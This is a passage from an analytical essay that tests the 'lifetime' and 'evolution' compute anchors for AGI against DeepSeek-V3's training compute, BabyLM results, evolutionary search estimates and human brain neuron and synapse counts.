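### A hundred thousand times the data, three times the compute

A standard approximation gives the compute needed to train a language model:

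training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, the network multiplies each active parameter by an incoming signal and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how the error depends on each parameter and on each signal, which takes about 4 more. Active parameters are the ones the network uses for a given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but sends each token through only 37 billion of them, so:

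6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13 ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

The time DeepSeek reported for this training is consistent with this result. The training took about 2.66 million H800 chip-hours, so each chip would have averaged about 3.4e14 FLOP/s. That's about a third of the chip's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal for a large training run. GLM-5, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, has about 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives 6.8e24 FLOP.

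DeepSeek-V3 therefore trained on about 100,000 times as many words as a child hears, but used only about three times the compute of the lifetime anchor. If we count only the brain's computation up to age 13, about 4e23 FLOP, the compute ratio is eight. Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed makes both compute ratios uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction, but even a ratio 100 times higher would leave the compute gap far smaller than the data gap.

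The two gaps differ because a brain does far more computation per word. By age 13, it has done about 4e15 FLOP for every word it has heard, and most of that computation was for things other than language. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3e11 FLOP per word, over 10,000 times less. Multiplying the lifetime anchor by 100,000 to correct for the data gap would therefore be a mistake.

The data gap would become a compute gap if AGI needed as much computation per word as a brain and as many words as a language model. Multiplying 4e15 FLOP per word by 11 trillion words gives about 4e28 FLOP, 40,000 times the lifetime anchor. Cotra combined similar assumptions in her neural-network anchors, which base the network's size on the brain and its data requirements on machine learning. That's a large part of why even her short-horizon median, 1e31 FLOP, is so far above the lifetime anchor.

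DeepSeek-V3's training run shows that a system can make up for much of its data inefficiency by training on more text, using little compute per word. But DeepSeek-V3 isn't AGI, so we can't conclude from the run that 3e24 FLOP is enough for AGI.

### What a network can learn from 100 million words

BabyLM is a yearly competition, started in 2023, to train the best language model on about as many words as a child encounters. Its Strict track allows up to 100 million words and its Strict-Small track up to 10 million. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest round with published findings. The organisers supplied a collection of transcribed speech to children, other dialogue, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles, though entrants could assemble their own.

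One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing gets 50%. Some models trained on 100 million words did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. So most of a large model's training text seems unnecessary for learning this kind of grammar.

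Other abilities were much weaker. All the models scored below people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They did barely better than guessing on a test of basic world knowledge. In a paper at the same workshop, Askari and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation.

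The organisers also considered testing the models by giving them instructions and examples in a prompt, but found that models trained on so little data couldn't reliably learn that way. They cite earlier work finding that the internal circuits for this ability appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Learning a new task from a few examples is close to what makes people so data-efficient, so this may be the most important ability the models lacked.

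Even the grammar result may overstate the models' ability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared several of these studies and found that models trained on child-scale data generally don't reach human level on tests of syntax. It also points out that most of the models read their data 3 to 10 times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers had argued that people can go on learning from their memories of what they heard. Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has justified treating this as equivalent to rereading the whole collection.

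The repeated passes give the models more exposure to words than a child gets, but the models use very little compute. One of the third round's baseline models, GPT-BERT, had about 120 million parameters and trained for 12,330 steps of 131,072 tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens including repeats. The formula above gives 1.2e18 FLOP, about 350,000 times less than a brain uses by age 13. So BabyLM's results for small networks don't show what a network with a brain's compute could do with a child's number of words.

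The competition gives mixed evidence on whether more compute would help. In 2024, models trained on more passes through the data scored higher, which is one reason the organisers then limited total exposure to 1 billion words in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small. Under those limits, they saw no strong relationship between compute and scores in either track. But the limits also kept entrants from training for longer, which is one of the simplest ways to use more compute.

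The 2026 round keeps the same limits, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports the best interim scores in that track in early May, on each language's version of the grammar test, as 81% for English, 82% for Dutch and 79% for Chinese.

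### Four explanations for the gap

At least four things could explain why children need so few words. These explanations lead to different predictions and have different consequences for the lifetime anchor.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What it would mean for the lifetime anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Innate biases about particular subjects, such as grammar or objects | A network with the right biases should need far less data on those subjects, especially when it starts out | Too low, because it leaves out the cost of finding the biases |
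| Richer and self-chosen data | An ordinary network should learn much more from a child's sights and interactions than from the same number of written words | Roughly right for the learning itself, because it covers all of the brain's processing |
| A very large network trained on little data | Enlarging a network without adding data should close the gap | Roughly right, because it already covers the running of a brain-sized network |
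| A better learning algorithm | A change in training method should reduce data needs across many subjects, including ones that evolution never met | Right or too high for the learning itself, but it leaves out the cost of finding the algorithm |

These can all be partly true. The first and last also overlap, because evolution supplied both the brain's learning algorithm and any more specific biases.

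### Giving a network a head start

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little language to work out grammar from examples alone, and so must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tested how much a built-in bias can reduce the data a neural network needs.

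They began with a program that generates artificial languages, each a set of letter strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". The program generates languages with short rules more often than ones with long rules, so it is biased towards simplicity. They then trained a neural network to learn such languages. In each round, they trained a copy of the network on a few strings from one language, tested it on other strings from that language, and adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better. After many rounds, the starting weights suited the whole family of languages that the program generates.

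On 56 languages it hadn't practised, the network with a head start learned from roughly as few examples as a Bayesian program built for the task. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many as the Bayesian program.

The head start hardly mattered for English. Both networks trained on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, or one to four years of hearing at the rates above. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. The network with a head start reached 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75, a difference of about 0.006 bits per word. The difference was larger, 51.2 against 57.4, with a small network and one thirty-second of the text. The head start also helped with sentences that repeat a structure many times, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

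This fits the prediction that a bias helps most when data is scarce. But the bias cut the data needed tenfold on toy languages and hardly at all on English, which is far too little to explain a 100,000-fold gap. A bias designed for human language might do much better than one designed for short rules about letters, but nobody knows how to write one down.

Two later critiques question even the tenfold saving. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) note that McCoy and Griffiths scored their networks on only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which the networks had seen in training. Well and colleagues tested one of the published networks on a language whose strings consist of some number of A's followed by the same number of B's. The Bayesian program had learned this rule for strings of any length.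 After 1,000 training examples, the network could tell when a string should end only if it had no more than 38 A's, and 100,000 examples raised this limit only to 45. The network also got worse on new strings when it was trained for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had trained it. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* also rejects the conclusion that the head start let the network learn English rapidly.

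Well and colleagues accept that the method may find good starting weights, but argue that it doesn't give the network a lasting preference for simple rules. If they're right, a developer can't assume that a bias copied into a network this way will last.

The experiment also shows that learning from less data can take more compute. The Bayesian program needed few examples, but it took between a minute and seven days to learn one artificial language, and running it on 8.5 million words of English wasn't feasible. The network already trained on 25,000 other languages took at most two and a half minutes per language.

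### Counting what a child sees

A comparison of words leaves out nearly everything a child perceives, and counting it can show that the child receives more data than the model. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch et al., 2006) estimates that a human eye sends the brain about 1e7 bits per second. A child who is awake 13 hours a day has been awake for about 2.2e8 seconds by age 13, so one eye has sent about 2.8e14 bytes. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens come to about 6e13 bytes at four bytes each. By this count, the child has received about five times as much data as the model. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has often made a similar argument.

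But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child sees the same kitchen thousands of times, and one moment's view is almost the same as the next. Text is much denser, since people wrote it to pass on things worth knowing. Children born blind receive none of this visual data and still grow up able to reason, speak and learn a profession, which is strong evidence against the idea that vision makes up for the missing words. They do hear, touch and act on the world, so some other part of a child's experience could still matter a lot.

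Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested what an ordinary network can learn from a child's point of view. A child in Australia occasionally wore a head camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the recordings, which covered about 1% of the time he was awake and contained roughly a quarter of a million spoken words. Their network learned to give matching internal codes to a video frame and the words spoken at about the same time, and different codes to frames and words that didn't go together.

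They then tested whether the network could match a word such as "ball" to the right one of four pictures from the child's surroundings. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 67%. On pictures of objects against plain backgrounds, which looked less like the training video, the head-camera network scored only about 35%.

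A network with no special knowledge of words or objects can learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience. This weakens the argument that children must have innate biases to link words to things. But matching 22 common words to pictures is a small part of learning a language, and the network could only recognise the objects, not talk about them.

BabyLM's results with richer data are less encouraging. One track lets models train on images with captions, and in 2024 no entry beat the organisers' own models. The only entry in 2025 scored below them. The organisers suspect that part of the problem may be that they supplied the images already converted into numerical codes.

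Making the text more childlike hasn't reliably helped either. Bazin and colleagues found that child-appropriate text had mixed effects. Child-directed speech made up only about 10% of the training data for the winner of the second round's main track, and the winner of the third round's 10-million-word track used none. Many teams have tried presenting easy text before hard text, as parents tend to do, without consistent gains. Basing the order on what is currently difficult for the model has worked better, which offers some support for the idea that choosing one's own data matters.

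Children also get answers to what they say, so the 2025 round let models practise with a larger language model as a teacher. In the winning entry, the small model continued stories and the teacher scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The entry did only slightly better than the organisers' baseline, and the organisers concluded that this kind of interaction doesn't yet work as well as ordinary training on text. Having stories marked is still very different from handling objects and asking questions about them, as a child does. None of these experiments gives a network the ability to seek out what it most needs to learn.

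### Can a bigger network make up for less data?

The brain has 1e14 synapses and a child hears 1e8 words, which is about a million synapses per word. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, trained on 22 tokens per parameter. Larger networks generally learn more from each token, so the brain's size alone might explain how it learns from so few words.

The usual scaling formulas suggest that size can't do this alone. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results of over 400 training runs:

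loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. For an infinitely large network, the middle term disappears. If that network were trained on a child's roughly 100 million words (1.3e8 tokens), the last term would still be about 2.2 and the loss would be 3.9. The formula gives a lower loss, 2.6, for a network with only a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, about 150 times as many.

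The formula comes from networks that read their data only once and had far more of it than a child gets, so it may not hold here. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied training with little data and unlimited compute. They trained larger networks on many passes through 200 million tokens, used stronger safeguards against memorising the text, and averaged the predictions of several networks. Extrapolating to unlimited compute, they estimated that this approach could match a standard training method while using about a fifth of the data.

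That's a real saving, but closing a 100,000-fold gap would take several more steps of the same size. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) looks at another way to use more compute on the same text, which is to run it through the same layers repeatedly. A brain-sized network would still be far larger than any network in these experiments. If the brain's size does explain its data efficiency, the brain must be using that size in a way current networks don't, so its efficiency would also depend partly on its learning algorithm.

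### A better learning algorithm

People can master subjects their ancestors never encountered, such as quantum mechanics, which suggests that the brain has a good general method of learning. But adults bring decades of earlier learning to each new task, so their data efficiency doesn't show how efficiently a newborn's brain learns. A fair comparison for an adult is a trained language model, which can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

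The BabyLM results favour this explanation over one that relies only on better data. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* lists changes to network design and the training task, along with cleaner data and careful tuning, among the most consistent sources of improvement in the first round. The winner of the third round's 10-million-word track also changed the training task. It hid some words in each passage for the model to fill in, and kept adjusting which words it hid to favour those the model predicted poorly.

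Progress has been slow, though. GPT-BERT won in 2024, and in 2025 none of the new entries in the 100-million-word track beat the organisers' versions of it on average score. In three years of competition, entrants have found useful improvements but no method that learns like a child. Such a method may only work at the scale of a brain, in which case the competition's small networks couldn't reveal it.

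### What the lifetime anchor leaves out

Innate biases and a better learning algorithm are the two explanations that could make AGI harder than the lifetime anchor suggests, because in both cases evolution did work that the 1e24 FLOP doesn't include. If a child's advantage came only from a large network and rich experience, the anchor would already include nearly all the computation involved. A developer might still have to supply the experience, for example by simulating a world for the machine to explore.

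Where text is plentiful, language models can make up for starting without a child's advantages by training on more of it. For the abilities these models have, this has taken little extra compute. DeepSeek-V3's training run used only about three times the compute of the lifetime anchor, and that total includes all the extra compute due to its poor data efficiency, whatever the cause.

The data gap matters more for abilities that leave little text behind. The web has trillions of words, but far fewer complete records of someone running a laboratory for a year or learning a trade from the beginning. A machine that needed 100,000 times as many examples as a person couldn't get them from text. Its developers would have to generate the experience in simulations or real trials, at a much higher cost per example, or find a way for it to learn from less.

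## Would AI developers have to repeat evolution's search?

Evolution found the human head start in learning by trying out an enormous number of animals. If developers could find a substitute only through the same kind of search, they would need about as much compute as the evolution anchor, which is 17 orders of magnitude above the lifetime anchor. The compute they need therefore depends largely on how much of that search they can skip.

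### Where the figure of 1e41 comes from

Cotra reached the evolution anchor by multiplying three quantities:

1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal = 1e41 FLOP

Almost all animals have neurons, so she assumed nervous systems evolved around the time animals split from other organisms, roughly 600 million years ago. That's 1.9e16 seconds, which she rounded to 1e16.

The other two figures describe nematodes, the group of tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*. Estimates of how many are alive at any moment range from 1e20 to 1e22. For a worm, 1e4 FLOP/s works out to a little over one FLOP per synapse per second, compared with 1 to 10 in Cotra's figure for the human brain.

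She assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode because tiny animals were probably about as common for nearly all of those 600 million years as they are now. Today's 7 billion people together do about 7e24 FLOP/s, which is close to the nematodes' 1e25, but there were no people for nearly all of that time.

The time is probably right to within about a factor of two. The population is less certain, since modern estimates span a factor of 100 and there are no worm counts from 500 million years ago. The computation per animal is the least certain. Carlsmith's range for computing whether a neuron fires gives 3e4 to 3e8 FLOP/s for a worm's 302 neurons. Using this range would raise the anchor to between 3e41 and 3e45 FLOP.

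Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead of animals. They assumed that each of the world's 1e19 insects has about 1e5 neurons, like a fruit fly. They then multiplied the total by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 1e25 neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, so simulating all of them for Cotra's 1e16 seconds would take 1e44 FLOP, a thousand times her figure. The coarsest models they mention would lower the total to about 1e41 FLOP, and the most detailed would raise it to about 1e51.

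Cotra's distribution for this anchor is also wide, with a standard deviation of at least five orders of magnitude, and it leans towards lower requirements.

### The cost of a world to evolve in

People sometimes treat the evolution anchor as an upper bound, reasoning that repeating what nature did would surely work. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra's figure covers only the animals' nervous systems. Nervous systems respond to their surroundings, so a developer who reran evolution would have to simulate the surroundings too.

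Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) tried to estimate the compute needed to simulate the environment in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Sempere had suggested the video game Minecraft as an example of a simple world, which needs hardware that delivers about 5e11 FLOP/s. Running that hardware for 1e16 seconds takes 5e27 FLOP, which is negligible next to the evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP. Using a computer for simulating the atmosphere would raise the total to about 4e29 FLOP, also negligible. A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose reached a much higher estimate of 1e60 FLOP by allowing one FLOP per second for every atom in 1e10 people, multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment.

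These figures differ so much mainly because they assume different amounts of detail for each animal. Simulating one Minecraft world shared by the whole planet takes almost no compute. But if each of the 1e21 animals needed its own surroundings in that much detail, the environment would take 5e48 FLOP, which is 50 million times the anchor. If simulating a worm's surroundings took no more compute than simulating its nervous system, the total would only double.

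Shulman and Bostrom argue that simple environments may be enough to evolve intelligence. They think the best environment is unlikely to be the one that copies nature as closely as possible. A developer could design a world that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, and leave out features that only reward fast reflexes or sharp eyesight.

This is plausible, but it weakens the case for treating the anchor as an upper bound. We know that a planet full of weather, predators and parasites can produce human intelligence because it did, whereas nobody has shown that a simple artificial world can. So 1e41 FLOP could be far more than developers need, but it doesn't guarantee that they would succeed.

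### An estimate from sunlight

Ege Erdil, a forecasting researcher, proposed estimating evolution's computation from the energy available to it. Earth absorbs about 4e24 joules of sunlight a year. He used Landauer's principle to convert this into a maximum number of bit erasures, then reduced the result because one FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, real systems use far more energy than the theoretical minimum, and most sunlight plays no part in evolution. This left about 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years.

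Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy people use. They divided the energy a human body uses each second by the FLOP/s of its brain to get the energy used per FLOP. They reasoned that this conversion should give an upper bound, because the average joule of sunlight surely produced less computation than the average joule of human food. They also did the calculation with the brain's energy alone.

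| Basis for the energy cost of a FLOP | Lower bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | 6e35 | 6e41 | 6e46 |
| Whole human body | 2e35 | 2e37 | 2e40 |
| Human brain alone | 2e36 | 9e37 | 6e40 |

They adopted 2e40 FLOP as their upper bound, a fifth of Cotra's figure, but the method they describe doesn't seem to produce that number. A person uses about 100 watts, so at 1e15 FLOP/s each FLOP takes 1e-13 joules. A billion years of sunlight is 4e33 joules, enough for 4e46 FLOP at that rate, which is about two million times their bound. The difference must come from other settings in their spreadsheet, which they don't explain in writing.

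I would not lower the anchor on this basis.

The result also depends on the same uncertain figure for the brain's FLOP/s as Cotra's other anchors, and it leaves out the compute needed to simulate an environment. Ahuja and Schmidt warn that converting sunlight into FLOP might be fundamentally flawed.

### Why a deliberate search could be cheaper

Natural selection wasn't directed at producing intelligence, and it did a lot of work that a developer could avoid. For example, the number of worms alive depends on how many the soil and sea can feed, and Cotra thinks this was probably far more than an efficient search would use. If a millionth as many animals could have made the same progress in the same time, the anchor would fall to 1e35 FLOP. But smaller populations produce fewer useful mutations, so the real saving is hard to guess.

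Selection also gets very noisy feedback. An animal with a slightly better brain may still drown in a flood before it breeds. Suppose a mutation raises the average number of surviving offspring by 0.01, while luck makes that number vary by about 1 from one animal to the next. Detecting the mutation's benefit then takes roughly (1/0.01)² = 10,000 animals. A developer who tested mental ability directly and cut the noise tenfold would need only about 100 trials.

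Shulman and Bostrom list further inefficiencies in evolution's search. Much of selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Better brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them, especially where most animals die young. The same lethal mutations keep recurring. Extinction can also wipe out a useful innovation, which evolution then has to find again, whereas a developer can keep a copy. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of compute, and that they have no good basis for choosing between these figures.

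Developers also have a better way to search. Natural selection uses little information about each animal beyond how many offspring it left. Gradient descent gets feedback on every parameter at once, using about three times the compute needed to run the network. Getting the same information by changing one parameter at a time would take a billion runs for a network with a billion parameters. The advantage over evolution is smaller than this suggests, because sexual reproduction lets evolution test many mutations at once. Gradient descent also requires tracing how each parameter affects the score, which takes a lot of compute when the score depends on a lifetime of learning. Its advantage may therefore be smallest in the search for a better learning rule, which is what a developer would most want from evolution.

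Cotra's main evidence that developers can be more efficient than evolution is that they already have been at some tasks. AlphaStar's whole training run used less compute than the evolution anchor assigns to one second of evolution. If developers were only as efficient as natural selection, she argues, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. This is good evidence that particular skills don't require as much compute as evolution used, but AlphaStar couldn't learn new skills the way people do. Cotra gave a 10% chance that developers would need more compute than the evolution anchor. She thought someone could defend 25%, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

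### How lucky was evolution?

The anchor also assumes that one Earth's worth of evolution is enough to produce human-level intelligence. It was enough here, but Shulman and Bostrom point out an observation selection effect: nobody could have observed evolution failing to produce intelligence on their own planet. There might be a smooth path from simple nervous systems to human intelligence, so that most planets with life get there, or it might take so much luck that only one living planet in 10^1000 does. Either way, every civilisation that studies its own past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet.

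How much the evidence is worth depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers of some kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. All of those beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether that was easy or hard, so the observation doesn't change the odds between the two.

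Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there are 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as if it doesn't, so the odds shift towards easy evolution by that factor. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to reaching such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the same rule, anyone who gives even the slightest chance to there being infinitely many observers like us would have to be certain that there are.

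If luck did play a large part, a developer who reran evolution once would probably fail, but they could run that search for longer instead of simulating as many planets as nature needed. If human intelligence required n hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all in time t is proportional to t^n while success is still unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson's model, as Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, has about six hard steps and one civilisation that spreads through space per 1e20 planets. With six steps, running a single search about 2,000 times longer makes success 1e20 times more likely. With three steps, the same increase requires a search about 5 million times longer. Erdil used Hanson's model to conclude that the correction for luck is probably no more than six orders of magnitude.

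### Crows, octopuses and the timing of evolution

Humans would find intelligence among their own ancestors however hard it was to evolve. Abilities that evolved separately in other animals, such as crows, are better evidence of how hard the search was, because humans could have existed without them.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny, worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools. Without training, one captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from the first nervous systems to abilities like these probably wasn't extremely hard.

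The evidence doesn't cover what came before or after that stretch of evolution. These animals all inherited their neurons from the same ancestor, so evolving neurons could have taken extraordinary luck. The ancestor might also have had some less obvious feature that made later progress possible. Eyes, for instance, have evolved in many lineages, but they all use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had.

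No crow or octopus has reached human-level intelligence. Their brains might work in a way that doesn't extend that far, just as a chess program doesn't become a general reasoner by getting better at chess. But the absence of a second human-level species is weak evidence of such a limit, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so. Humans already occupy the niche of dominant tool-user, and all other hominins are extinct.

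Shulman and Bostrom infer from the timing of evolution that at most one hard step is likely to fall in this last stretch, the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Hanson compares hard steps to locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. Among the few people who succeed, each hard lock takes about the same time on average, however difficult it is, and about as much time is left over at the end. Earth probably has about 1.1 billion years of habitability left, which suggests that there were only a few hard steps, spaced hundreds of millions of years apart. If there were seven, only 21% of the planets that evolved intelligent life would have done so as early as Earth.

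This reduces the worry about luck but doesn't remove it, because a single step could still be very improbable. The model also assumes that hard steps occur randomly at a constant rate, and that no early evolutionary change can permanently prevent intelligence from evolving.

### Learning from what evolved minds wrote

Language models avoid much of evolution's search by learning from its results. People with evolved brains wrote the models' training text, which reflects what those people notice, want and infer. A network that learns to predict the text can pick up some of this without repeating the search.

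Writing that text took a great deal of computation. At one word per second, about typing speed, a person would need 1.1e13 seconds to write the 11 trillion words in DeepSeek-V3's training data. If a brain does 1e15 FLOP/s, the writers' brains would have done about 1e28 FLOP, some 3,000 times the compute of the training run, not counting what they did to learn their subjects. The training run used about as much compute as the evolution anchor assigns to a third of a second of evolution.

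In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is "crappy evolution" (*AGI is still a decade away*). He meant that it's the practical way to give a system built-in knowledge and intelligence before it starts learning by trial and error. He doesn't think it produces the same kind of mind as evolution, because animals are born with abilities, whereas language models imitate documents and become what he calls ghosts.

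Karpathy described a case where starting from text seems to have made training much more effective. At OpenAI, he worked on an early project to train a program to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. A program that starts by pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Developers now start from a language model, and the resulting programs work much better. Hardware and training methods improved over the same years, so starting from text doesn't explain all of the improvement, but the early failure shows how much trial and error a search can take without a good starting point.

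Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for acquiring knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, while pretraining fills a network with facts. Karpathy replied that pretraining stores facts but also builds circuits that let the model learn from examples in its prompt. He thinks the stored facts may hold models back, and he would like to remove some of them and keep the "cognitive core" that does the reasoning.

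The finding that such circuits appear after a few billion tokens of training supports Karpathy's side of this. Text can give a network a way to learn as well as knowledge. But unlike a person's learning, what a model learns from a prompt doesn't carry over to the next conversation unless someone saves it and supplies it again. Karpathy told Patel that the ability to keep learning was among the main things AI agents lacked. What a model learns from a prompt is also much more detailed than what it retains from training, which Karpathy compared to a hazy memory of something read a year ago. Patel calculated that one version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 320 kilobytes in its working memory for each token of a prompt, but about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text.

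### What text may fail to carry over

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more doubtful that text can replace evolution. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that pretraining is meant to provide what humans get from both evolution and childhood, but that evolution might "have an edge". He said a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

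Sutskever gave the example of a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. He could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions act as part of a value function, a way of judging how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. If evolution built this kind of judgement into people, a model might not learn it from text.

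One patient Sutskever remembered reading about isn't much evidence for this, and the injury could have damaged more than the patient's emotions. Sutskever himself said pretraining might supply such a value function. People often write about regret, boredom and fear, and about the decisions those feelings led to. But a model could learn to predict what a frightened person would write without using anything like fear to judge its own plans.

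Training without a value function would probably take more compute but still be possible. Sutskever thinks a system could learn the same things without one, only more slowly. A model that takes a thousand steps to solve a problem and gets a score only at the end gets no early signal that it has chosen a bad approach. He also thinks human emotions are fairly simple, perhaps simple enough for people to map out. In that case, developers might be able to design a substitute by hand.

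Text may also leave out much of how people learn. A published proof rarely includes the weeks of failed attempts before it, and people can't write down the rules by which their own synapses change. Language models have to develop their own methods of learning, using whatever traces people left in writing. If these methods aren't good enough, developers may still have to search for better ones, but they could start from a network that already reads and writes.

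## How much of the brain could an AGI do without?

The human brain runs a body as well as doing cognitive work. It regulates the heartbeat, responds to hunger and cold, and controls the muscles used to walk or catch a ball. An AGI only has to do the cognitive work. A compute estimate for the whole brain therefore includes processing that developers could leave out, which would make AGI easier than the lifetime anchor suggests.

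How much of the brain an AGI could do without depends on how much of the brain's computation goes to running the body, and on whether thinking still works without it. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a tightly folded structure at the back of the head, best known for coordinating movement. Leaving it out would remove about four fifths of the brain if we count neurons, but much less if we count synapses.

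### Where the neurons are

*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reviews cell counts from the brains of four men. The researchers broke each region down into a uniform liquid, counted the cells in small samples and scaled up to estimate the total. *Distribution of neurons in adult brain*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements, gives the same study's figures for the share of neurons in each of the remaining parts of the brain.

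| Part of the brain | Neurons | Share of neurons | Share of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 19% | 82% |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 80% | 10% |
| Everything else | about 0.7 billion | 0.8% | 8% |

The hypothalamus and brainstem control most of the functions that keep the body alive, and both are in the last row. So are the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, and the basal ganglia, which help to select actions. Even if an AGI needed nothing in that row, leaving it all out would save less than 1% of the neurons. It might also remove something useful, because a machine needs a signal that indicates when it has done well, and on Byrnes's account the brainstem and hypothalamus supply some of the signals that train the cortex.

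Neuron counts are uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) points out that a sample of four brains only narrows the average for men to between about 73 and 99 billion neurons. A later study of five elderly women used the same method and gave 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) reports an older microscope count of 109 billion neurons in the cerebellum alone. But the counts differ by only roughly a factor of two, and in every count, most of the neurons are in the cerebellum.

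Elephants show why a neuron in the cerebellum shouldn't count for as much as one in the cortex. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. If every neuron contributed equally to thinking, elephants should be far better at it than people. But 251 billion of those neurons were in the cerebellum, leaving about 6 billion for everything else, compared with about 17 billion in a person. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the huge cerebellum might be related to specialised senses and movements.

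Most neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which are tiny and receive very few inputs. The human granule cells that researchers have reconstructed have only three dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. A cortical neuron, by contrast, has thousands of synapses.

### Counting synapses instead

Most of a neural network's parameters are connection strengths, so they correspond more closely to synapses than to neurons. As a rough estimate, if each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons has 1,000 synapses, the cortex has 16 trillion. If the cerebellum has five synapses for each granule cell and 10,000 to 100,000 for each of its 15 million Purkinje cells (the large neurons that carry the output of its outer layer), it has about 0.5 to 2 trillion, or 3% to 10% of the total for both regions.

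Measurements of the cortex give much higher synapse counts. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (Tang et al., 2001) reports an average of 164 trillion synapses in the brains of five young men. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* gives about 150 trillion, based on 20 billion neurons with about 7,000 synapses each. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* also lists an older figure of 60 trillion. The quick estimate is therefore too low by a factor of 4 to 10.

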